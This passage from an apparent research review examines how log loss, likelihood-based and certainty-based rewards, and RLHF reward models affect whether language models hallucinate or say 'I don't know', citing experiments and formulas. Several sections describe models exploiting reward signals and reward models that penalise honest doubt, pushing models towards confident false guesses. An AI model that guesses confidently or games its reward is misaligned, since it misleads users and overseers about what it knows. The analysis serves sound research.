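A model can therefore avoid errors if δ is large, but log loss works against this. Take any model and multiply the probability of every response above the cutoff by a factor s, then rescale so that the probabilities again add up to 1. Let a be the share of the training distribution above the cutoff and b the probability that the model gives to the same responses. The average log loss changes by

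−a ln s + ln(1 − b + bs)

At s = 1 the slope of this expression is b − a, and δ is the absolute value of that slope. Unless δ is zero, a small change in s lowers the loss. In the birthday example, a model that abstains 98.5 per cent of the time has a δ of about 0.69. Reducing s until the model abstains 30 per cent of the time lowers its loss from 7.09 to 4.74. Training can find this improvement if the model is flexible enough to make such a simple adjustment, and Kalai and colleagues assume that large models are.

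A small δ is a weak requirement because it compares the model with the text at only one cutoff, while the usual measures of calibration compare them at many levels of probability. Even a model that gave every plausible response the same probability would have a δ of zero. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's results for GPT-4 as evidence that base models are calibrated in practice. GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Those results come from a multiple-choice test, however, and Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that calibration on such a test differs from the calibration of freely written text that their theorem uses.

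Wagner and Abend's objection to the earlier proof is correct about what a question-answering system should do. But the later theorem requires only that log loss produce calibrated models, whether or not calibration is desirable. It still applies to base models, and it implies that a model that rarely errs on such questions must have moved away from the distribution it learned in pretraining.

Kalai and colleagues also reject the stronger conclusion that hallucinations are inevitable. A program that used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Kalai and Vempala had already suggested that models may need post-training to reduce hallucinations of this kind, though it would make them somewhat less calibrated. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect reinforcement learning to make guessing worse.

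### Facts that appear only once

The bound is informative only if we know something about the misclassification rate. For facts that follow no pattern, we can estimate that rate from the training text. Alan Turing devised a method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. The fraction of the sample made up of items seen exactly once is close to the probability that the next item will be new. If 20 per cent of the birthday statements in a large sample are about people who appear only once, about 20 per cent of further statements from the same source will be about people who haven't appeared at all.

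Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate as the number of questions that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by N, the number of training examples. Abstentions count towards N but never as singletons.

Training provides no information about the birthday of someone who never appeared with a date. We can therefore imagine that nature picks the true date only after training has finished. However the model labels the 365 dates for that person, its expected misclassification rate on them is one half. Doubling this, as the main theorem does, gives the full share of statements about unseen people. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

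error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, we should expect a base model to err on at least about 20 per cent of birthday questions. The formal guarantee approaches this figure only for large samples. With perfect calibration and 100 million examples, the minimum is 18.0 per cent. With one million it is 7.7 per cent, and with ten thousand the formula gives no minimum above zero. These totals count only birthday examples, so a large training corpus doesn't raise the minimum if it contains few of them.

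The estimate can't be much too low either, because Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated procedure whose error rate is at most the singleton rate plus 13/√N. The procedure memorises every answer in the training text. For a person it hasn't seen, it abstains at the rate found in the text and otherwise picks a date at random, as the base model does in the birthday example.

### What abstentions in the text change

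Kalai and Vempala's original theorem did not include questions or abstentions. In the later version, each question has its own probability of getting an answer rather than "I don't know". Abstentions lower the bound, because if 30 per cent of the replies in a text are abstentions, its singleton rate can be at most 70 per cent. The bound disappears only if the text contains no answers to the questions in this class that the model would otherwise get wrong.

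More abstentions in the text mean fewer errors, but they don't teach the model to abstain specifically on the facts it lacks. In the theorem, how often the text answers a question is independent of whether that question appeared in the model's training sample. A model that reproduces the text's distribution will therefore give dates for people it knows nothing about, and 364 out of 365 of those dates will be wrong.

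The theorem explains why a model gives some false answers where it should abstain, but it doesn't show that such answers are more probable than abstentions, which the second step of the claim requires. If people decline to answer questions about obscure birthdays 90 per cent of the time, a calibrated base model will too.

### Where the theorem applies

The result for singletons assumes that the training text is free of errors and that each fact can be written in only one way. It also assumes that people ask the model the same mix of questions that appears in training. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when any of these assumptions fails, which is plausible but isn't part of the theorem.

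The facts must also be arbitrary, so that the known ones don't help predict the unknown ones. Kalai and Vempala's version allows some patterns, as long as no unseen statement is far more likely to be true than the average unseen statement. They see no statistical reason for a model to make mistakes in arithmetic, because it can learn a rule. They also see none for it to invent references to books and articles, because real references usually appear many times in CVs, catalogues and other papers. They suggest that invented references may come from limited capacity, since a model has to store many other kinds of information.

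That weakens the link between the theorem and the lawyer in Yudkowsky and Soares's example. Well-known precedents also appear in many documents, so the singleton rate doesn't explain why a model would invent a precedent. The more general theorem can still apply, because a model may be bad at telling real citations from false ones for reasons other than rarity.

Kalai and colleagues give a simple example of a model that can't represent a distinction the task requires. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two. In "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He", the last two words are "out of", so the model must give "her mind" the same probability after each. If the two sentences are equally common and each has one valid ending, "her mind" or "his mind", the model is wrong at least half the time, no matter how many more examples of these sentences it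 is trained on.

### A test with controlled facts

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025; published in *PNAS* in February 2026), Miao and Kearns tested how rare facts, calibration and errors are related by controlling how often each fact appeared. For their simplest models, they took facts about films from IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They copied each fact a random number of times and drew training samples from this pool. They varied the share of facts that appeared only once by changing the distribution of the number of copies.

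They trained bigram models, which predict each entry from the one before it, on 10,000 statements and had each model generate 10,000 more. A statement counted as a hallucination if it wasn't in the full list of true facts. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 per cent.

With perfect calibration, the theorem would predict a rise about twice as steep. But the models became less calibrated as the share of rare facts increased, and the bound subtracts miscalibration. Miao and Kearns also found that the exact relationship varied considerably with the model and the data. Their results support the direction of the effect, but they aren't enough to calculate a model's hallucination rate from its training text alone.

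They then tested the role of calibration by keeping the share of rare facts fixed and giving extra weight to a small part of the training data, sometimes only 5 per cent of the examples. This made the models overconfident about the repeated facts. Hallucination fell significantly in six of the eight configurations, by up to 40 per cent, without reducing accuracy. The result fits the theorem's prediction that a model can make fewer errors by becoming less calibrated. It also counts against the common practice of removing all duplicates from training data.

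The models did this by shifting probability towards facts they had learned well. Every training statement was a fact, so the experiment is no evidence of how often a model would abstain. The paper tests a theorem by Kalai and Vempala, whose initials and affiliations match those of its listed reviewers, A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech.

### Copying an expert who knows more

An older, less formal argument leads to a similar conclusion. In the error-free text that the theorem assumes, anyone who gives a date knows it is right. The model learns how often such people answer, but it doesn't learn everything they know. Leo Gao's essay *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021) makes the general point that a model trained to copy an expert who knows more than it does will learn to assert things it doesn't know. Schulman applied the argument to language models in the 2023 Berkeley talk that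 Goldberg drew on.

Suppose an expert is asked for 100 birthdays, answers 95 correctly and says "I don't know" to the other five. The model has learned 40 of those 95 birthdays and can't distinguish the five questions the expert declined from the other 55. It achieves the lowest log loss by abstaining on each of these 60 questions with a probability of 5/60, or about 8 per cent, and otherwise guessing. On average it gives about 40 correct answers and 55 wrong ones, and abstains five times, as often as the expert does, although it has learned fewer than half as many birthdays as the expert knows.

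The mismatch can also make the model decline too often. If the expert knows only 40 of the birthdays and the model knows those and 55 others, copying the expert teaches the model to decline about 55 questions it could have answered. Imitation therefore does not inherently favor plausible answers, but it makes the model abstain at a rate that suits the expert's knowledge instead of its own.

A reward that scores errors below abstentions can correct the mismatch, because it depends on whether the model's own answer is right. Better demonstrations could also help. A developer could ask the model each question several times and write "I don't know" as the demonstration wherever it usually fails, though they would need to repeat this for each new model. The model would still learn by log loss, but the abstentions would reflect its own knowledge. This weakens the stronger version of Goldberg's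 argument, that imitation itself is to blame.

Gekhman and colleagues ran an early test of the argument's first half in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). The test is now mainly of historical interest because it used PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. They fine-tuned the model to answer questions from memory and varied the share of training examples whose answers it didn't already know. The model learned the unfamiliar examples more slowly than the familiar ones, and its tendency to hallucinate increased roughly in proportion as it learned them. Kalai and colleagues summarise the pattern as an initial fall in hallucination followed by a rise.

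This supports the idea that teaching a model to state facts it doesn't know also makes it less reliable on other questions. More recent work suggests that how often each new fact appears in training also matters. When Miao and Kearns fine-tuned language models on short biographies, ordinary training gradually improved accuracy, but hallucination stayed high. Models trained on data with fewer facts that appeared only once hallucinated less and spent less time on learning plateaus. Both studies used only imitation training, so they don't show whether a reward that penalises false answers would have done better on the same questions.

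## Experiments that rewarded likelihood itself

Before large language models, neural chatbots had the opposite problem from the one in the claim, as they said "I don't know" far too often. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a network on 20 million conversation pairs from film subtitles. They searched for its most likely replies with a beam search, which built replies one token at a time and kept the 200 most likely partial replies at each step. For the message "what is your name", the top three replies were "I don't know.", "I don't know!" and "I don't know, sir." The first reply that gave a name ranked much lower.

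The ranking used the average log-probability per token, which was −0.91 for "I don't know." and −1.55 for "My name is Robert." If each reply is five tokens long, the network gave the first about 25 times the probability of the second.

Only 0.45 per cent of sentences in the subtitles contain "I don't know", so frequency alone doesn't explain why the phrase was favoured. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), a later account of the same work, points out that dull replies are much alike, while interesting ones vary. Film characters presumably give their names more often than they say they don't know them, but that probability is split among "Robert", "John" and every other name. The birthday example works the same way when abstentions have a single wording.

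These results contradict the second step of the claim, because the most likely completion was an abstention. But the abstentions weren't admissions of ignorance in any useful sense. The network replied "I don't know what you are talking about" to "I'm losing my grip" and "I don't know" to "How come you never say it?" Four stock replies made up 32 per cent of its output, and at least one of them, "Oh my god", wasn't an abstention.

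A more thorough search for likely text made the replies duller. On a second dataset, of Twitter conversations, beam search gave less varied replies than greedy decoding, and its replies overlapped slightly less with what people had written.

Li and colleagues proposed to correct the objective by subtracting the general likelihood of a reply. If S is the message and T the reply, they chose the T that maximised

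ln p(T | S) − λ ln p(T)

"I don't know" is likely after almost any message, so the second term penalises it heavily. The researchers used this score, known as mutual information, only to choose replies and left the training loss unchanged. On film dialogue, the proportion of distinct words in the output more than tripled, and overlap with the real replies rose by 36 per cent. The top replies to "What is your name?" were now "Blue!", "Peter." and "Tyler.", and those to "How old are you?" included "Twenty-eight." and "Long." The program had no name or age, so choosing less likely text had replaced abstentions with invented answers.

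### Reinforcement learning against dull replies

Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, turned this idea into a reward. They first trained a network on about 80 million pairs of subtitle lines, and then used reinforcement learning to steer it towards replies with high mutual information. In the last stage, two copies of the network talked to each other for up to five turns, and each utterance a earned a weighted sum of three scores:

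- **Ease of answering (weight 0.25).** The score is minus the average of ln p(s | a) per token, taken over a list of eight dull replies s, such as "I have no idea". An utterance scores well if the other speaker is unlikely to give a dull reply to it.
- **Information flow (weight 0.25).** The score is −ln cos(h, h′), where h and h′ are the vectors that represent two consecutive turns by the same speaker. It falls when a speaker repeats itself.
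- **Semantic coherence (weight 0.5).** The score is ln p(a | the previous two turns) plus ln p(the previous turn | a), each divided by its length in tokens. The first term is the ordinary likelihood of the reply. The second comes from a network trained in reverse, to guess a message from the reply to it.

All the likelihoods came from networks that were trained on subtitles and stayed fixed during this stage. Only the first term of the coherence score resembles the reward in the claim's third step, and that term alone would have favoured "I don't know". The reverse term works against that reply, because the message before it is hard to predict from "I don't know".

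Li and colleagues measured how long conversations lasted before one speaker gave a dull reply or repeated itself. The average was 2.68 turns for the original network, 3.40 when mutual information selected the replies, and 4.48 after reinforcement learning. Human judges comparing the last two systems preferred whole conversations from the reinforcement-learning system 72 per cent of the time and from the mutual-information system 12 per cent of the time. For single replies, their preferences were nearly even, at 40 and 36 per cent respectively.

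The measure of length is somewhat circular, because it counts any of eight dull phrases as the end of a conversation, and the reward also penalises utterances that lead to eight such phrases. The paper doesn't report how often either system declined a question that it couldn't answer, but its examples show the direction of the change. Before this training, the reply to "What's your full name?" was "I have no idea", and afterwards it was "What's yours?" The reply to "How much time do you have here?" changed from "Not long enough. Sorry, sir." to "Ten seconds."

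Reinforcement learning with likelihoods in the reward therefore made "I don't know" rarer here, as the third step predicts, because the researchers regarded such replies as a fault and built the reward to remove them. The same networks produced more of these replies when decoded for likelihood alone.

### Models whose most probable output is empty

Beam search only approximates the mode, which is a model's most probable output. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the exact mode of a translation model for 2,169 English sentences. Adding a token to a partial translation can only lower its probability, so their program could discard any partial translation already less probable than the most probable complete one found so far. The most probable German translation was the empty string for 51.8 per cent of the sentences, and almost always for sentences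 longer than 40 tokens.

Ordinary decoding worked well only because it often failed to find the most probable translation. A beam search that kept ten candidates missed it for 57.7 per cent of sentences and never returned an empty translation. Its score for overlap with human translations was 30.3, against 2.1 for exact search, which always finds the most probable translation. In three other models, including a highly optimised one, the most probable translation was empty for between 26 and 48 per cent of sentences.

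Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that even a perfectly trained model can have a bad output as its mode, the single most likely output. Suppose a fraction ε of the training examples are bad outputs, drawn evenly from a set of ten. If a sentence has 20 equally good translations, the mode is good as long as ε is below one third. A scientific paper might have 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, in which case ε would have to be below about 8 × 10⁻³⁰ for the mode to be good. The more ways there are to answer well, the more easily a rare stock output can become the mode, even though sampling would almost never produce it.

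One example is a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand. The empty translation had a probability of about 1 in 2,700, about five times that of "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people."

Yoshida and colleagues also searched for the mode, or most likely output, of three versions of the seven-billion-parameter language model LLaMA on 1,000 instructions. The base model's mode was empty for 70.7 per cent of them, compared with 16 per cent for Alpaca and 7.7 per cent for Guanaco, two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. Such fine-tuning normally uses the same loss as pretraining, but the fine-tuning data always contained full responses, so the modes changed with the training text. An empty output is neither a plausible answer nor an admission that the model doesn't know. Yoshida and colleagues did not count abstentions.

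When the base model had a non-empty mode, or most probable response, the instruction was usually a factual question with a single answer. Hallucination matters most on such questions, and some of the modes were false. The modes of Alpaca and Guanaco both named "Apache" by The Shadows as the first British instrumental to top the American charts. The correct answer is "Telstar" by The Tornados. Alpaca gave its exact sentence a probability of about 15 per cent.

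The second step of the claim thus holds for some questions and fails for others. A false answer can easily be the mode if the model puts much of its probability on that one answer, but when the probability is spread over hundreds of candidates, a stock reply can be more likely than any of them, as happened with the names in the subtitles. These searches used small models by current standards, because exact search takes a great deal of computation on larger ones.

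### Rewarding the probability of a reference answer

Since 2025, several groups have used likelihood as the reward for training models to reason. The reward depends on the probability that the model gives to a reference answer after reading a question x and writing some reasoning z. Let q₁, …, qₙ be the probabilities of the n tokens in the reference, each conditional on x, z and the earlier tokens of the reference. The main rewards are:

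- **Probability:** q₁ × … × qₙ. This is the reward in VeriFree, the method of *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025).
- **Mean token probability:** (q₁ + … + qₙ)/n. *RLPR* (2025) introduced this version to remove limits on the length of the answer.
- **Log-probability:** ln q₁ + … + ln qₙ. *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses it to give partial credit for reasoning that makes the right answer more likely, where a correctness reward would give only 0 or 1.

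If a reference answer has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, the three rewards are about 0.012, 0.8 and −4.5. *DARL* (2026) describes rewards of this kind as the model's confidence in the reference answer. This is different from its confidence in its own answer, so a model that is certain of a wrong answer gets a low reward.

None of the three gives any credit for abstaining if the reference is an ordinary answer. If the model abstains with probability a after its reasoning, and gives the reference with probability c when it answers, the probability reward is (1 − a)c, which falls as a rises. For an obscure person's birthday, c is 1/365, so cutting abstention from 30 per cent to zero raises the reward by only 0.0008. The log-probability reward is ln(1 − a) + ln c, and the same cut raises it by 0.36 whatever the value of c. Log-probability therefore discourages the model from abstaining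 just as strongly on questions where it can only guess as on easy ones, while plain probability discourages abstaining most where the model is likely to be right.

Rewarding the mean token probability also weakens the pressure against answering "I don't know". Each later token's probability is conditional on the earlier part of the reference, so a model that tends to begin with "I don't know" loses reward only on the first token, which is a small part of the average when the reference is long.

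All this reverses if the reference answer is itself an abstention, but a developer would have to decide in advance which questions to label that way. The reward also depends on the exact wording. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such methods, notes that probability rewards give too little credit to correct paraphrases, so a model that preferred "I'm not sure" could score badly against a reference of "I don't know".

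Another weakness of using plain probability as the reward is that it gives little weight to reference answers the model rarely produces. The gradient in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* has one part that reinforces the reasoning and another that trains the model to write the reference answer, and the reward multiplies both. If the model gives "I don't know" a probability of one in a thousand, an example with that reference answer gets a thousandth of its full weight. With a log-probability reward, the second part is ordinary supervised fine-tuning at full weight, so the model can learn a reply it almost never gives.

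### What these rewards did in practice

Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared versions of all three rewards with a correctness reward and with supervised fine-tuning. They trained two instruction-tuned models with about three billion parameters each, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, on two sets of mathematics problems with short answers and two sets of tasks with long ones. For the short answers they included a weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001. These are their results for Llama on MATH, a set with about 7,000 training problems:

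| Training | Correct, greedy decoding | Correct, sampling | Perplexity of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 10.8% | 67.3 |
| Correctness reward | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.9 |
| Probability reward | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.1 |
| Log-probability reward | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, no reasoning | 14.4% | 10.0% | 2.6 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss per token. A value of 2.2 means that the model was roughly as uncertain about each token in the reference as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely options.

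With greedy decoding, the three rewards led to similar accuracy. With sampling, the model trained on log-probability did worse, because it still spread its probability over several answers. This matches the mathematical difference between the two likelihood rewards, since log-probability favours the full range of reference answers and probability favours the most common one. Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that when models trained on log-probability are wrong, they are at least not confidently wrong. The log-probability reward falls by 4.6 if the probability of the right answer drops from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, whereas the probability reward falls by only 0.0099.

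On DeepScaleR, the harder set of problems, the correctness reward raised Qwen's greedy accuracy from 14 to 38 per cent but raised its perplexity from 13 to 35. The log-probability reward achieved about the same accuracy with a perplexity of 1.8. Perplexity doesn't measure calibration directly, but these figures are evidence against the idea that every reward based on likelihood makes a model overconfident.

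Low perplexity doesn't make a model abstain. A model that spreads its probability over five answers will still write one of them. Kwiatkowski and colleagues don't list abstention among their outcomes, so the experiment can't show whether "I don't know" became rarer. Mathematics problems would be a poor test of this anyway, because each one comes with an answer, so declining is never right.

The results for long answers bear more directly on the claim's third step. When the references were mathematical proofs, the log-probability reward cut Llama's reasoning from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting. The model's perplexity ended at 3.04, the same as after supervised fine-tuning. With almost no reasoning left to reinforce, the model was learning to imitate the references, and a model trained this way would learn to abstain about as often as they do. The probability reward left perplexity at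 its starting value of 3.62, because the chance of reproducing a whole proof is so small that the model had almost nothing to learn from.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues kept the reasoning longer by strengthening the KL penalty or penalising short reasoning, but this hurt performance. They cannot fully explain the collapse. Early in training, shorter reasoning was associated with a higher log-probability for the reference answer, which may have started it. They also note that in an earlier study, JEPO, a close relative of the log-probability reward, beat supervised fine-tuning on long answers after about ten times as much training.

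*Checking the Checkers* tests how well RLPR's reward identifies responses that humans labeled correct. On general questions, the reward has about a 0.90 probability of scoring a randomly chosen correct response above a randomly chosen incorrect one, compared with 0.61 for a rule-based checker, 0.69 for a checking model and 0.5 for chance. The reward therefore separates right from wrong fairly well, but the comparison sorts responses only into correct and incorrect, so it doesn't show whether an honest abstention would score above a confident error.

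### Rewarding certainty

Some methods drop the reference and reward the model for being certain. Intuitor, from *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), uses self-certainty as its only reward. Self-certainty is the average of KL(U‖qₜ) over the tokens of the response, where qₜ is the model's distribution over the next token at step t and U is the uniform distribution over all tokens. A related method, RENT, rewards low entropy, so its score at each step is Σ qₜ(v) ln qₜ(v), summed over the possible tokens v. Both scores rise as the model concentrates its probability on fewer tokens, whether or not those tokens are correct.

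It is easy to see how this can entrench an error. Take a simple reward of the same kind, the log-probability of the model's own complete reply, and suppose the model starts with these probabilities:

| Reply | Probability | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong date | 50% | −0.69 | +0.34 |
| The right date | 30% | −1.20 | −0.17 |
| "I don't know" | 20% | −1.61 | −0.58 |

Reinforcement learning makes replies more probable when they score above average. The first update therefore makes the wrong date more probable relative to both the right date and "I don't know", which increases the wrong date's advantage in the next update. If "I don't know" had started at 50 per cent, the same process would have led to over-refusal.

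Scores that average over tokens complicate this, because the first token comes from the same distribution whichever reply follows, so the difference lies in the later tokens. Once a model has written "I don't", the word "know" is nearly certain. But if it has no idea when someone's birthday is and has written "1", it still has to choose one of ten second digits and one of twelve months, and each choice has high entropy. A certainty reward could therefore favour "I don't know" when the model has no candidate answer, much as the average log-probability did in the subtitle experiment, but it would favour a false answer when the model is firmly mistaken, as Alpaca was about "Apache".

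*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* reports that Intuitor matches GRPO, a common method that here rewards correct answers, on mathematical reasoning, and matches or sometimes outperforms it on other tasks, such as writing code. According to the paper, computing self-certainty with the current model during training helps prevent the model from exploiting the reward. These tasks have answers, so the results don't show how the model behaves when it should decline to answer.

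Accuracy can still increase in cases like the example above. If a model's most likely answer is right more often than not, making the model more certain of its answers helps on average, but it also makes its errors more fixed. Kwiatkowski and colleagues, summarising earlier work, say that rewards without a reference generally can't do better than rewards for correctness unless the model already produces right answers often enough, and that they tend to lead to exploitation or a loss of diversity. According to *RLPR*, self-rewarding methods remove diversity to exploit reasoning ability that the model already has. *RLPR* reports that the entropy of the output stayed healthy in its own training, and credits this to a separate technique called clip-high.

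*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) questions whether raising average self-certainty leads to lasting improvement, and proposes using the signal more selectively. The method ranks the token-level scores within each response, compares them with those of other responses to the same question, and turns the comparisons into rewards of 0 or 1. This changes which kinds of certainty earn a reward, but the method still uses no correct answers, so the reward itself doesn't distinguish justified from unjustified certainty.

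### Rewarding predictions of ordinary text

The last group of methods applies reinforcement learning to ordinary text, using whatever the writer wrote next as the reference. In Reinforcement Pre-Training, as Kwiatkowski and colleagues describe it, the model reasons at chosen points in a document and earns a correctness reward if its prediction of the next few tokens matches the text.

The reward's effect on abstention depends on the text, and a small difference in how people write can reverse it. In the birthday example, suppose the model has to predict only the first token of the reply. If 30 per cent of replies are abstentions that begin with "I", the model does best by always predicting "I", but if that share falls to 20 per cent, it does best by predicting "1", the start of a date.

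A method called RLP rewards the information that reasoning provides about the next token:

ln p(next token, with reasoning) − ln p(next token, without reasoning)

The reward is the log-probability of the actual next token with the reasoning, minus its log-probability without it. If reasoning raises the token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward is ln 2, or about 0.69. The subtracted term doesn't change which reasoning scores best, so the best reasoning is whatever gives the text the highest log-probability. As with log loss, a model does best by matching how often each continuation occurs, and it loses reward if it predicts dates where people usually write "I don't know".

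Neither reward measures whether a model declines questions that it can't answer. A model could get better at predicting documents by learning to recognise when a writer is about to admit ignorance, which is a different skill from recognising its own ignorance. To test the claim's third step with these methods, researchers would have to ask the same model a set of questions before and after training, separate those it can answer from those it can't, and count how often it abstains in each group.

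## Experiments with rewards learned from human preferences

Chatbot developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from people's opinions of a model's responses. The method remains popular, according to *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026). First, people compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model then learns to predict their choices. It usually starts as a copy of the language model, with a new final layer that outputs a single score. Finally, developers train the language model with these scores as the reward, usually under a KL penalty.

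The penalty alone can't make abstentions rarer, so if RLHF does, the cause must be the raters' choices, what the reward model learns from those choices, or how training exploits the reward model's scores.

### From a comparison to a reward

The reward model gives each response a score R. Its training lowers the average of

−ln σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. Suppose raters who see a date and "I don't know" choose the date a share w of the time. The loss is lowest when the difference between the two scores is ln(w/(1 − w)). Putting this difference into the formula for the best model under a KL penalty gives

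new odds of a date = old odds × (w/(1 − w))^(1/β)

A slight preference among raters can become a strong one in the model. If raters choose the date in 55 per cent of comparisons, its reward is higher by 0.2. At β = 0.1, that is enough to raise the share of dates in the birthday example from 70 to about 95 per cent. Even a 52-to-48 split raises it to 84 per cent.

Which way raters lean depends partly on whether they check the facts. Suppose a share v of them look up the date and choose it only if it is right, while the rest always choose the date because it looks more helpful. If the date has a probability c of being right, raters choose it with probability 1 − v(1 − c). A reward model that can't tell right dates from wrong ones will then score dates above abstentions whenever c is greater than 1 − 1/(2v):

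| Raters who check | The reward favours answering if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 75% | 33% |
| 60% | 17% |
| 50% or fewer | 0% |

If all raters check the answer, the threshold for guessing is the same as under a correctness reward with an error penalty of 1. If half or fewer check, any chance of being right is enough to justify a guess, as it is under a plain correctness reward. Human approval can therefore favour guessing even if every rater who notices an error penalises it.

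Raters may also never see an abstention. The responses they compare usually come from language models, and if those models seldom say "I don't know", the reward model has to extrapolate from similar text, such as answers that express doubt. Most of the evidence is about these hedged answers.

### How raters treat doubt

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined four sets of comparisons used to train an open reward model. They searched the responses for expressions of uncertainty such as "I'm not sure" (weakeners) and expressions of certainty such as "I'm certain" (strengtheners). Weakeners appeared in 5.02 per cent of rejected responses and 4.47 per cent of chosen ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected responses, appearing in 2.95 per cent of them and 2.72 per cent of chosen ones.

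When raters compared the types directly, they chose text with weakeners 9 per cent less often than plain text and 8 per cent less often than text with strengtheners. They also preferred plain text to text with strengtheners, so they were mildly biased against doubt but did not favour emphatic certainty. If they treated abstentions the same way, the bias against them would be about the size of the 52-to-48 and 55-to-45 splits above, which is enough to matter when β is small.

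However, these counts don't control for answer quality. Zhou and colleagues also put exam questions to nine chatbots from 2023, and answers with weakeners were right 32 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for those with strengtheners. If the same was true of the responses in the preference data, raters may have rejected some hedged answers simply because they were worse.

Another of their experiments suggests why a guess can win approval without sounding boastful. They showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities, each with the opening words of an AI assistant's answer, and asked whether they would rely on the assistant or look the answer up. Participants relied on the assistant nearly 90 per cent of the time when it began with a strengthener, and about as often when it began with a plain phrase such as "The answer is". When it began with a weakener, they chose to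 look the answer up about 90 per cent of the time. A reader will therefore probably take "15 June" on its own as a confident answer.

### What reward models learn

Zhou and colleagues also tested the open reward model, which was built on the language model DeBERTa. They gave it a question about a country's capital and only the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's", so the score couldn't depend on whether the capital was right. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86. The order matches the raters' preferences, but an unfinished sentence is an unusual input, so the gaps may differ in size for full answers.

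Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models on complete responses from RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is better than the other. They added a line to each response stating the writer's confidence, either low (0 to 3 out of 10) or high (7 to 10). The reward models consistently scored the same response higher when the line stated high confidence, whether the response was the better or the worse of its pair. The bias was weaker when the prompt didn't ask for a confidence rating.

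The reward models in both studies are now old, but Fein and colleagues found the same bias in newer ones. They tested the DeBERTa model again alongside four recent models, one of which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Each answer came in two versions, "The answer is X" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". A good reward model should score a wrong answer higher if it admits doubt. This is how often each one did so on school mathematics, on the exam questions of MMLU, on factual questions with plausible wrong answers (PlausibleQA) and on a mixed set of tasks (BigBench):

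| Reward model | Mathematics | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 27% | 38% | 31% | 39% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2% | 3% | 6% | 10% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3% | 6% | 24% | 17% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 6% | 28% | 63% | 9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 1% | 2% | 8% | 10% |

The newer models are much better at identifying good responses overall, but most of them penalise doubt more consistently than the old one. The penalty is large enough to outweigh correctness. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B, the leaderboard's top model, scored a hedged correct answer above an unhedged wrong one only 46 per cent of the time. Across the five models, hedging the correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

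AllenAI-Llama-8B is an exception on PlausibleQA. It scored the plain right answer above the hedged one 85 per cent of the time when it could pick out the right answer among the plain versions, but only 24 per cent of the time when it couldn't. Its scores therefore favoured hedged answers mainly where it lacked the knowledge to judge, which is what a developer would want. On mathematics, the same model penalised hedging almost regardless of its own knowledge, so it doesn't seem to behave this way in general.

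Fein and colleagues could remove most of the bias without retraining. A reward model represents a response internally as a vector before it computes the score. They averaged the vectors of hedged answers, subtracted the average for plain answers, and rescaled the difference to a unit vector p, which points in the direction of expressed doubt. They then replaced each vector h with

h − (p · h)p

so that the score no longer depended on that direction. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the average cost of hedging a correct answer fell from 27.1 percentage points to 0.8. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 across the five models stayed at 70.1 per cent. The penalty for doubt is thus largely separable from the models' other judgements of quality, and a preference reward doesn't need it in order to work.

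A hedged answer such as "I'm not sure, but I think it's 15 June" still gives a date, while "I don't know" gives none. A reward model that penalises hedged answers will plausibly penalise "I don't know" too, but the experiments with hedges and confidence ratings don't test this. Fein and colleagues also didn't train a language model on either the original or the corrected scores.

They measured how closely these rewards follow likelihood, which bears on the literal reading of the claim's third step. They calculated how much more probable each of 4,800 responses was under one of ten language models than under the others. The absolute rank correlation between this figure and the reward averaged only about 0.1, although it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some pairs of models. This measure leaves out any likelihood the ten models have in common, so it can't rule out a general bonus for ordinary-sounding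 text. It does suggest that preference rewards depend little on how well a response matches a particular model's typical output.

### Training a language model on these rewards

A biased reward affects the language model only if training exploits the bias. Leng and colleagues first compared two published models with the versions from before preference training. Stated confidence varied in the earlier versions but was near the top of the scale in the later ones. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar shift in the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, where models trained on human feedback used more expressions of certainty than of uncertainty and the base models did the reverse. Both comparisons used finished models, which may also differ in ways other than preference training.

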